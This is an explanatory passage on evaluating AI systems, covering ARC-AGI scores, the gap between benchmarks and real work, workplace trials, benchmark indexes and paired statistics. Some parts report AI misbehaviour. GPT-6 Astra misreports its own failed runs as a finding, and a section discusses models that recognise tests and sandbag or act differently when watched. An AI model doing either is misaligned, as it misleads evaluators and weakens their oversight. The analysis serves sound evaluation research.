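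The tests required models to draw inferences from facts they had been given. A model given "femps are heavier than glons" might have to work out that glons are lighter than femps, or combine two facts to infer a third. On a set of reversed facts about fictional people, models scored close to 100% with in-context learning and close to zero with ordinary fine-tuning. In-context learning also tended to do better at combining facts. However, fine-tuned models managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge.

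The researchers then had the model reason about the facts in its input and added its inferences to the fine-tuning data, which greatly improved generalisation. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to reproduce a fact in the direction it was written, while a model with the fact in its input could reason in either direction.

In-context learning is therefore the better first choice when the new information fits in the input and users will ask questions that require inference from it. Fine-tuning can be better when there is too much material for the input, or when the task requires practice rather than a few facts. In experiments by Naim and colleagues, for example, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B handled large numbers that the prompted version could not, though neither version could handle lists longer than those it had seen. Fine-tuning can also damage other skills, so the company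 needs to retest the model on its old tasks.

Competition entries on the ARC tests have used both methods. The best score in the 2024 competition came from test-time training, in which the system briefly trains on each new task's examples before answering. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that adapt to ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. They try a few actions at a time and save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files they can consult later. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. However, one submission used weights that Frieder had already improved by reinforcement learning, so not all of its learning happened within the games.

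### The ARC-AGI record

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 on an ARC-AGI-2 task.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced these puzzles with simple games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or even the goal, so it has to work them out by acting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

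The table shows how scores have changed. The o3 result comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra's later ARC-AGI-2 score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest competition results and GPT-6.2 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores. The "standard" and "adapter" test setups differ in how much of its earlier reasoning a model can keep.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
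|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | About 20% | Search through hand-written operations |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% | Test-time training |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% | General-purpose model |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | Small model with artificial practice tasks and test-time training |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | General-purpose model |
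| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% | Runs offline |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official setup at launch |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% / 99.9% | Standard / adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% / 100% | Standard / adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Standard |

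Zvi Mowshowitz reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), while Faisal reports 81.2% in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

#### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. If the baseline is $h$ and the agent takes $a$ actions, its score for the level is

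$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with an upper limit slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. The official test stops an agent at five times the human figure to save money. Thinking and tool calls inside the model do not count as actions.

Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on levels 2 and 4, takes twice as many actions on levels 1 and 3, and fails level 5. Its score for the game is

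$$\frac{1(0.25)+2(1)+3(0.25)+4(1)+5(0)}{15}\approx47\%$$

The game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 67% here. The final result is the average score across all games.

An agent that finished every level with five times the baseline's actions would score only 4%, so a score below 1% does not mean that an agent solved fewer than 1% of the levels. But the launch scores were still very low. An agent that matched the baseline on the easy first level of a game and failed every other level would earn 6.7% for that game. It would score 0.50% overall if it did this in about one game in 13 and earned nothing in the others.

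An agent can score 100% without beating the human baseline on every level. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the first level but 5% fewer on each of the other four, the extra credit from those four makes up for the first. The human reference is also higher than an ordinary person's expected score, because each level's baseline leaves out everyone who failed that level. A person who completes three of the five levels can score at most 40%.

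*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency as a measure of learning efficiency. This measure captures one part of Chollet's idea well, since an agent that forms the right hypothesis early wastes few moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the squared term penalises exploration heavily, so an agent that learns the rules thoroughly before trying to win can score badly. The measure also does not account for the computation used or everything the model learned in pretraining, both of which matter to efficiency in Chollet's sense.

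#### One model, two amounts of memory

In the Standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. Both setups use the same weights, so the 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from how much of its earlier work the model can reuse.

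The same account gives GPT-6 Astra's results and the total cost of each run at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Very high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the Standard setup, more reasoning per action raised the score and lowered the total cost, because the model needed fewer actions. A plot of the score would therefore slope up against reasoning effort but down against dollars. With the adapter, scores are so close to the ceiling that they show almost nothing about the value of extra reasoning.

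OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about the right test setup before GPT-6 Astra appeared. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that every benchmark measures a model together with the technical setup around it, and published higher results from its own interface. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons require a standard approach without company-specific settings.

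Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. The Standard setup is suited to comparing how well models perform with the same limited memory. Results with the adapter are better evidence of what a customer can get from a model whose interface preserves its reasoning. The adapter also makes the test closer to the human one, since the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves.

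The ranking of the models depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 9 to 11 points in the Standard setup. ARC Prize does not state the setup for its list of results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra has 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72%. The list probably shows adapter scores, because its figure of 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon matches that model's adapter score in Faisal's report, not its Standard score of 49.8%. If so, the 2.3-point difference between the top two models is equivalent to little more than one of the 55 games in the set used for commercial models.

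Results from setups written specially for ARC-AGI-3 are harder to interpret. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened, and plan with it. Their result shows how much a good method can help, but they used the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. They also reran games that scored below 80 with another model or setting and kept the better result, which favours lucky runs.

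### When a novelty test becomes familiar

Once developers know the format of a test of adaptation to new tasks, they can train a model on millions of similar generated tasks, even if no test question leaks. This training may cover the likely rules so well that the model hardly needs to adapt, and its score then reflects skill gained in training rather than the ability to adapt.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is convincing evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, but it does not show how much this raised its score.

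ARC-AGI-3 was designed to make such preparation less useful. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are deliberately different from the public games. Every game also had to be distinct from the others. Two games failed this test if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. Early experiments suggested that narrow preparation did not carry over to other games. A setup that researchers had built by hand raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it.

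That experiment tested hand-written strategies, and training on thousands of imitation games could carry over much better. Verified scores rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September, a little over five months after the test's full launch. General progress or practice with similar games could explain the rise, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

Even if GPT-6 Astra had practised on other grid games, its scores would still be meaningful, because it had to discover the rules of private games and used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Such practice does not undermine the claim that a model can quickly learn unfamiliar grid games. The broader claim that the model can adapt to any new kind of task needs a test in a format that developers have not seen. Evaluators should record the first results on a new format before developers have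 time to prepare, because those results are the most informative for this purpose. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but Faisal reports that it will test the invention of new ideas, so a low first score might reflect the harder goal rather than the unfamiliar format.

### Whether such tests predict useful work

A buyer may not care how fast an agent learns an abstract game. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (*On the Measure of a Model*, 2025) argue that tests of "intelligence" such as ARC fail to predict how well language models do what people want. They compared models' ARC-AGI scores with their rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and with their results on science questions, programming questions and the extraction of names from text. Models with higher ARC scores often did no better on the other measures.

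They propose measuring generality instead, which they first define as average performance over a broad range of tasks:

$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

where $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s performance on task $t$ and $Q$ says how likely each task is. This has the advantage of not requiring anyone to agree on what intelligence is.

The comparison between ARC-AGI-2 scores and LMArena votes is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2025, most general-purpose models scored only a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and scores that are all near zero cannot predict much. LMArena votes also reflect style and helpfulness, which ARC was not designed to measure. The comparison does show that ARC scores are a poor basis for choosing a chatbot. A stronger test would take agents whose ARC scores vary widely and measure their performance on tasks that require them to learn something new.

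The proposed alternative also has gaps. A single value of $f_M(t)$ does not measure learning, so the two X-ray classifiers would look equally good or very different depending on when the hospital tested them. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that an average can hide where a model fails, and add a second measure of generality that is higher when successes are concentrated in a narrow band of difficulty. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 2 has only 1.2. Evaluators therefore cannot use this measure to rank models unless they also report how difficult a task each model can solve.

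In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize argues that its games are relevant because real tasks also require agents to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but success at the games may not predict success at real tasks, even if both make these demands. The games give clear feedback when a level ends, and an agent can often try again after a mistake. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the ARC result impressive but expects many problems on open-ended real tasks, and the best performance in areas where a computer can check the answer.

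The most useful test for the airline would plot each candidate agent's learning curve on the airline's own kind of work. The airline could write several fictional loyalty schemes, give each agent the rules and between 0 and 20 solved cases, and measure how many new requests the agent handles correctly. If the agents ranked in the same order on this test as on ARC-AGI-3, the airline would have some reason to consult ARC scores the next time it chose an agent.

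## Comparing test results with performance in real use

Testing an agent on the airline's fictional loyalty schemes would measure how quickly it learns new rules, but real work can still differ from the test in at least five ways.

| | In the airline's test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Complete requests in clear English | Missing booking numbers, several requests at once, photographs of tickets |
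| Scoring | A program checks the final booking | Customers and managers judge the whole conversation |
| Interface | The evaluator's software calls the model directly | Customers use an app that adds instructions, filters and a time limit |
| Users | A fixed script | People who react to what the agent writes |
| Consequences | Every error counts the same | A wrong refund costs more than a slow reply |

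Any of these differences can raise or lower performance, and nobody can work out their combined effect from the test score. The final measurement therefore has to be made where the system will be used.

In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) distinguish evaluations that compare learning methods from evaluations that predict what will happen in an application. They liken asking "Is this a good model?" to asking "Is this a good glass?", because the answer depends on whether the glass is for a toddler or for serving wine to one's boss. They examined 200 conference papers on computer vision and language processing and found that most of the common metrics were fairly insensitive to the type of error.

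Accuracy gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight. In every 1,000 images at the first hospital, the X-ray classifier misses 35 cases of pneumonia and raises 45 false alarms. Another classifier might miss 5 cases and raise 75 false alarms. Both are 92% accurate, but a hospital where a doctor reviews every alarm would probably prefer the second.

### A screening system in Thai clinics

An older case shows how much a test on stored images can leave out. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google had built a classifier that detected this damage in photographs about as accurately as specialists. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System...* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the classifier in use in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses who took the photographs.

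In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 393 (21%) as too poor to grade. Its designers had made it refuse doubtful images to avoid wrong diagnoses. But many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken properly, and they sometimes thought they could read a rejected image themselves. A patient with a rejected image might have to travel to a specialist on another day. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

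If the system were right about 95% of the images it accepted, it would give a correct result for only 75% of all images. The study was about how the clinics worked, and it does not show that the classifier misread more images there than in the laboratory. A test set of readable images could not have revealed the problem, but a short trial in one clinic probably would have.

### Code that passes its tests but is not ready to use

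Software benchmarks usually score code by running automatic tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared this scoring with human review. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes a trial of early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time (±19 points). Reviewers read a subset of its code and found none that a maintainer could merge (add to the project) without changes. The code often did its main job but had too few tests of its own, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

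The second comparison used SWE-bench Verified, which has some faulty tests that reject correct code. The Decoder reports that four developers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 contributions from AI agents. METR (2026) found that the developers would have merged only about half of the contributions that passed the automatic tests. On average, the share they would merge was 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to do its main job.

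Maintainers also disagree about human-written code, so the researchers included some that was known to be good, as LeadDev describes. Suppose the maintainers would merge 70% of that code and 35% of the agents' code that passed the tests. Dividing 35 by 70 gives an adjusted rate of 50%. This adjustment is reasonable if maintainers are as likely to reject good code from an agent as good code from a person.

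Human contributors normally revise their code after feedback, but the agents had no chance to, so METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what they can do. The rejection of half the code matters to a company that wants to use such code without review, while one whose programmers will review it anyway needs to know how long the repairs take. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so this rejection rate may not apply to current ones.

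### The same model behind two interfaces

Most people use a language model through an app or website, but evaluators usually send questions through an API, which lets one program call another. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. They took 198 questions from BBQ, the test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. They asked each question three times through the API and three times through the ChatGPT website without web search, then did the same with web search, which gave 4,812 responses.

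| Test and interface | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | Questions with inconsistent answers, search off | Questions with inconsistent answers, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, API | 81.9% | 77.8% | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| BBQ, website | 79.1% | 75.9% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, API | 88.5% | 80.6% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| SafetyBench, website | 85.9% | 84.4% | 12.3% | 8.4% |

Web search lowered accuracy in every row, by up to 8 points. On SafetyBench it also reversed the ranking of the interfaces, so an evaluator who tested only the API without search would have picked the wrong interface for users who search. The drop is less surprising for BBQ, whose questions are about invented people.

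The differences between interfaces were smaller and less certain. With search off, the website's disadvantage was statistically significant on SafetyBench but not on BBQ. The odds ratio on SafetyBench was 0.53, meaning the odds of a correct answer on the website were about half those through the API. Encarnación and colleagues write that website responses were roughly half as likely to be correct, which confuses odds with probability. If the API answers correctly 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying these by 0.53 gives the website odds of 4.8 to 1, or a probability of 83%.

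Random variation explains some of the disagreement between the interfaces, but not all of it. On BBQ without search, an API response and a website response to the same question disagreed 13% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two API responses and 10% for two website responses. Only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in responses from both interfaces, though repeated searches through one interface might also find different pages.

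The study covers one model during one week, and its website tests were done without logging in. Its results don't show whether hidden instructions, filters or the search system caused the differences. A company can avoid guessing by testing the product its customers will use, with the same settings.

### Running a trial on real tasks

A trial in the workplace can deal with several of these differences at once. The airline could run one as follows:

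1. Draw requests at random from last month's records, including the awkward ones. If managers choose requests that seem suitable for an agent, the result will apply only to those.
2. Write the standard before anyone sees the agent's work. It should list what an acceptable reply needs and which faults, such as refunding the wrong customer, make it unacceptable whatever its other merits.
3. Give the same requests to experienced employees, with the same information and tools as the agent.
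4. Remove names and other signs of authorship, mix the replies, and have at least two people grade each one separately.
5. Record which replies the graders accept, how often they agree, and how long an employee needs to repair each rejected reply.
6. Let the agent handle a small random share of live requests, with a limit on refunds, and compare complaints, costs and repeat calls with those for the remaining requests.

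The employees' replies show how strict the graders are. Accepting 70% of the agent's replies is a poor result if the graders accept 95% of the employees' replies, but a good one if they accept 72%. Blinding can fail because AI writing is often recognisable, so the airline should also ask the graders to guess who wrote each reply. If they usually guess correctly, their opinions of AI may have influenced the grades.

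Whether a model succeeds at a task can depend on the standard used to judge its work. Fortune (2026) reports an MIT study in which models from late 2025 produced "minimally sufficient" work on about 65% of tasks, but their success rate never exceeded 50% when the standard was "superior" work. An airline might accept the lower standard for a question about luggage sizes but not for a reply to a bereaved passenger.

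Even a high acceptance rate does not guarantee that the agent saves time. Suppose an employee takes 8 minutes to write a reply, 3 minutes to check the agent's reply and 10 minutes to fix a bad one. If 80% of the agent's replies are acceptable, the employee spends an average of 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 minutes per reply. If only 40% are acceptable, the average is 9 minutes, and the airline would save time by not using the agent.

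### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has run trials of this kind on its own research and design work. On 17 November 2026, it reported results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Graders scored the work by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

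Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre, but on research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own trial.

An earlier round in October used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

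In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored models' work against a rubric, a list of requirements that they would also apply to an employee's work. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch could hand the task over to a model that scored 100%, but a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because the models may have met the easier requirements and failed the harder ones.

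In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A grader using a rubric might give credit for running the experiment and writing a clear report, but the report's main conclusion would still be wrong.

Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a trial useful for comparing new models, but it lowers the average score. If 11 tasks average 65%, adding back one with a score of 100% would raise the average to 68%. An estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do should include the removed task.

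#### How much a small trial can settle

These results are good evidence that the models were not ready to replace Epoch's staff, since every model fell short on every task. The 17-point gap is less certain. Suppose two models do the same 11 tasks, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 25 points from task to task. The 95% margin on the average difference is then

$$2.23\times\frac{25}{\sqrt{11}}\approx17\text{ points}$$

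so a gap of 17 points would be only just distinguishable from chance. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin would be about 10, and the same gap would be fairly convincing. As with benchmark questions, repeated attempts cannot make up for a small number of tasks.

Epoch's tasks also reflect the needs of one research organisation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it poor at software engineering. Both rankings can be right for the kinds of work they cover, but a law firm would learn more by testing models on 30 of its own files.

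### What a single index can predict

Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Ho and colleagues estimated all three by making the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

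The capability scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, they estimated a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for GPT-4o. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula would predict scores of 88% for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-4o. Epoch publishes the index on a different scale, on which Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

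The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If model A did better than model B on one benchmark, and B did better than C on another, the fit will usually place A above C. It can also track progress over several years, whereas a single benchmark often becomes too easy within months.

A single index summarises existing scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions matched the results with an average $R^2$ of 0.81. However, the formula was fitted using these scores, so this does not show how well the index would predict results on a new benchmark.

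A better check used time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The researchers fitted the relation between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

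#### What the index leaves out

The formula predicts equal scores on every benchmark for two models with the same $C_m$, so it cannot represent one model being better at code and worse at images than the other. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

Separate indexes for different subjects recover some of the information lost in an overall index. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that needs a programming agent should give more weight to the software engineering result.

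The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count about twice as much without adding any new evidence. Most benchmarks also have answers that are easy to check, so the index may miss differences in models' judgement about which finding matters or how a chart should look. That could explain why two models with similar index scores were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, though chance could also account for some of the gap.

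A buyer can reasonably use the index to reduce 20 candidate models to four or five, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough, because the formula doesn't include the buyer's tasks or the standard the buyer needs.

### When a model recognises a test

Modern language models often detect signs that they are being tested, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to break a rule. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

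A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. The 96% is also hard to interpret without a comparable figure for ordinary use. If the model considered the same possibility in 95% of real conversations, doing so would hardly distinguish tests from use, but if it did so in only 2%, it could behave differently in the two settings.

In capability tests, whether a model recognises the test matters mainly when it fails. A model that recognises a test can answer wrongly on purpose, but it still can't produce a correct proof that is beyond its ability. A high score on a secure test with sound scoring is therefore good evidence of capability, whether or not the model recognised the test. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability if it may have had a reason to hide it, such as expecting a high score to delay its release. The 96% does not show that Claude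 Mythos 5.2 hid anything. An evaluator who suspects a hidden ability can check by fine-tuning the model a little to elicit it.

Test recognition is a greater problem for tests of conduct. If a model refuses to misuse a password in a test it recognises, it might also refuse in real use, or it might have refused only because it suspected that someone was watching. Looking only at the cases where it expressed no suspicion seldom helps. If those were 4% of a 500-case test, only 20 cases would remain, and even if the model behaved well in all of them, its true rate of misconduct could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Those 20 cases may also be unusual in other ways, and a model may suspect a test without saying so.

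Evaluators can make tests more realistic by replaying real requests with the personal details removed. They can also give the model two versions of each case, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare its behaviour. If it misuses passwords in 1% of the first set and 6% of the second, the evaluator has direct evidence that recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. Equal rates are reassuring only if the model was less likely to identify the second set as a test.

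Live use gives the most realistic evidence of how a system behaves, but mistakes can harm people. The airline could first let its agent draft replies and propose refunds while an employee decides what to send. The agent may behave differently once nobody checks each reply, so the airline should keep the refund limit and continue to inspect a random sample of conversations after the trial ends.

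## A worked evaluation of two systems

In this invented case, an insurer wants software that sorts customers' letters into categories such as claims, complaints and cancellations. It must choose between two language-model systems, A and B, for each of two offices. The home office uses the same categories all year. The campaigns office gets a new set every few weeks, for example after a storm or a product launch.

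The insurer wants to know which system sorts more new letters correctly on average, with one fixed prompt, one attempt per letter and no web access. It writes this question down before any testing. An evaluator then runs both systems on 1,000 letters in each of six tests.

| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Public test | 90% | 84% |
| Fresh test, built to the same specification | 78% | 83% |
| Letters from another country | 70% | 76% |
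| New categories, no examples | 40% | 55% |
| New categories, 4 examples | 62% | 60% |
| New categories, 16 examples | 80% | 64% |

The evaluator also runs reference systems that never saw the public test. They score 1 point lower on the fresh test than on the public one.

### The leader on the public test falls behind

The insurer would buy A based on the public test alone. On the fresh test, A's score drops by 12 points and B's by 1. The reference systems' drop suggests the fresh letters are about 1 point harder, which would explain B's drop but leave about 11 points of A's unexplained.

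If the evaluator used a single reference system that scored about 80%, and all the scores were independent, the margin of error on each unexplained loss would be just under 5 points. A's loss is far too large to be due to chance. B's public score could still be inflated by a few points.

The two tests don't show why A's public score is too high. Its developer may have trained it on the public letters, or tried many versions against them and kept the best. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect, a score that does not carry over to comparable tests, so A would count as contaminated in either case. The paper also distinguishes gains that vanish when an evaluator rewords the same questions from gains that survive rewording but vanish on new questions. A's gain does not survive new letters, and testing A on paraphrases of the public letters would show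 whether it survives rewording.

Paraphrases alone would have been a poor substitute for fresh letters. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately leaked maths problems to four models during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so comparing the two would have revealed only 6 of the 25 points. If A's gain carried over to the same extent, the gap on paraphrases would have been less than 3 points, which is easy to miss.

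### How certain B's lead is

B leads by 5 points on the fresh test. Treating the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times0.22}{1000}+\frac{0.83\times0.17}{1000}}\approx0.0177$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 3.5 points, so B's true lead is probably between 1.5 and 8.5 points.

This calculation ignores the fact that both systems sorted the same letters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that uses it:

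$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the systems' results, letter by letter. Suppose B alone is right on 105 letters and A alone on 55. Then $r$ is about 0.5 and the margin narrows to 2.5 points. If the systems' mistakes were unrelated, $r$ would be 0 and pairing would gain nothing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single model's score, which would also give about 2.5 points here.

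Averaging several answers to each question can narrow the margin further. In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points without pairing for the gap to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. The insurer would gain less from averaging if its systems nearly always sorted a letter the same way each time.

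The margin can also be too narrow. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after accounting for questions about the same passage. If the insurer's 1,000 letters came from 250 customers who each sent four nearly identical ones, they would carry about as much information as 250 letters. The unpaired margin would double to about 7 points, and B's lead could be due to chance. Sampling one letter per customer avoids this.

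Comparing A and B on six tests also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models in all 15 possible pairs. Five differences were significant when tested individually, but only three were after correcting for the number of comparisons. Dividing the permitted 5% risk of error among the insurer's six comparisons widens the unpaired margin on the fresh test to 4.7 points, so B's 5-point lead is only just significant.

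### An inflated baseline makes A look fragile

Suppose comparable systems lose 6 points on letters from the other country, so a system's predicted accuracy there is its ordinary accuracy minus 6. Effective robustness is the system's actual accuracy there minus this prediction, and it depends heavily on which ordinary score the evaluator uses.

| Ordinary score | System | Predicted abroad | Actual | Effective robustness |
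|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | A | 84% | 70% | −14 points |
| Public test | B | 78% | 76% | −2 points |
| Fresh test | A | 72% | 70% | −2 points |
| Fresh test | B | 77% | 76% | −1 point |

A looks much more fragile than B when the public scores are the baseline. With the fresh scores, the margins of error are about 3.8 points for A and 3.5 for B, even if the 6-point rule is exact, so neither result is distinguishable from zero. A does worse abroad mainly because it is less accurate in general. It looked fragile against the public baseline because its inflated public score made the prediction too high.

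A significance test would not have caught the mistake, because the difference of −14 points is much larger than its 3.4-point margin of error. A developer who believed that figure might pay for foreign training letters when A needs to get better at sorting letters of every kind. An inflated ordinary score makes a system look less robust than it is, whereas the mismatched ordinary tests that Shi and colleagues studied made models look too robust.

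Even so, the results don't show that either system can stay within a tolerance of, say, 5 points, because A loses 8 points between the fresh test and the foreign letters and B loses 7. The insurer should also ask employees to sort some of the foreign letters, because if they often disagree, unclear labels may account for part of the loss. Taori and colleagues similarly chose shifted image tests whose labels people had checked, so that an ideal classifier would lose little accuracy.

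### A learns new categories faster

The last three tests use eight categories that the insurer has never used. The prompt lists the categories and the answer format. With 16 examples, A gains 40 points and B gains 9.

With no examples, B leads by 15 points. With four, A leads by 2 points, well within the margin of error of 4.3. A finishes 16 points ahead, with a margin of error of 3.9. B therefore generalises better, both to fresh letters and to letters from abroad, while A adapts better.

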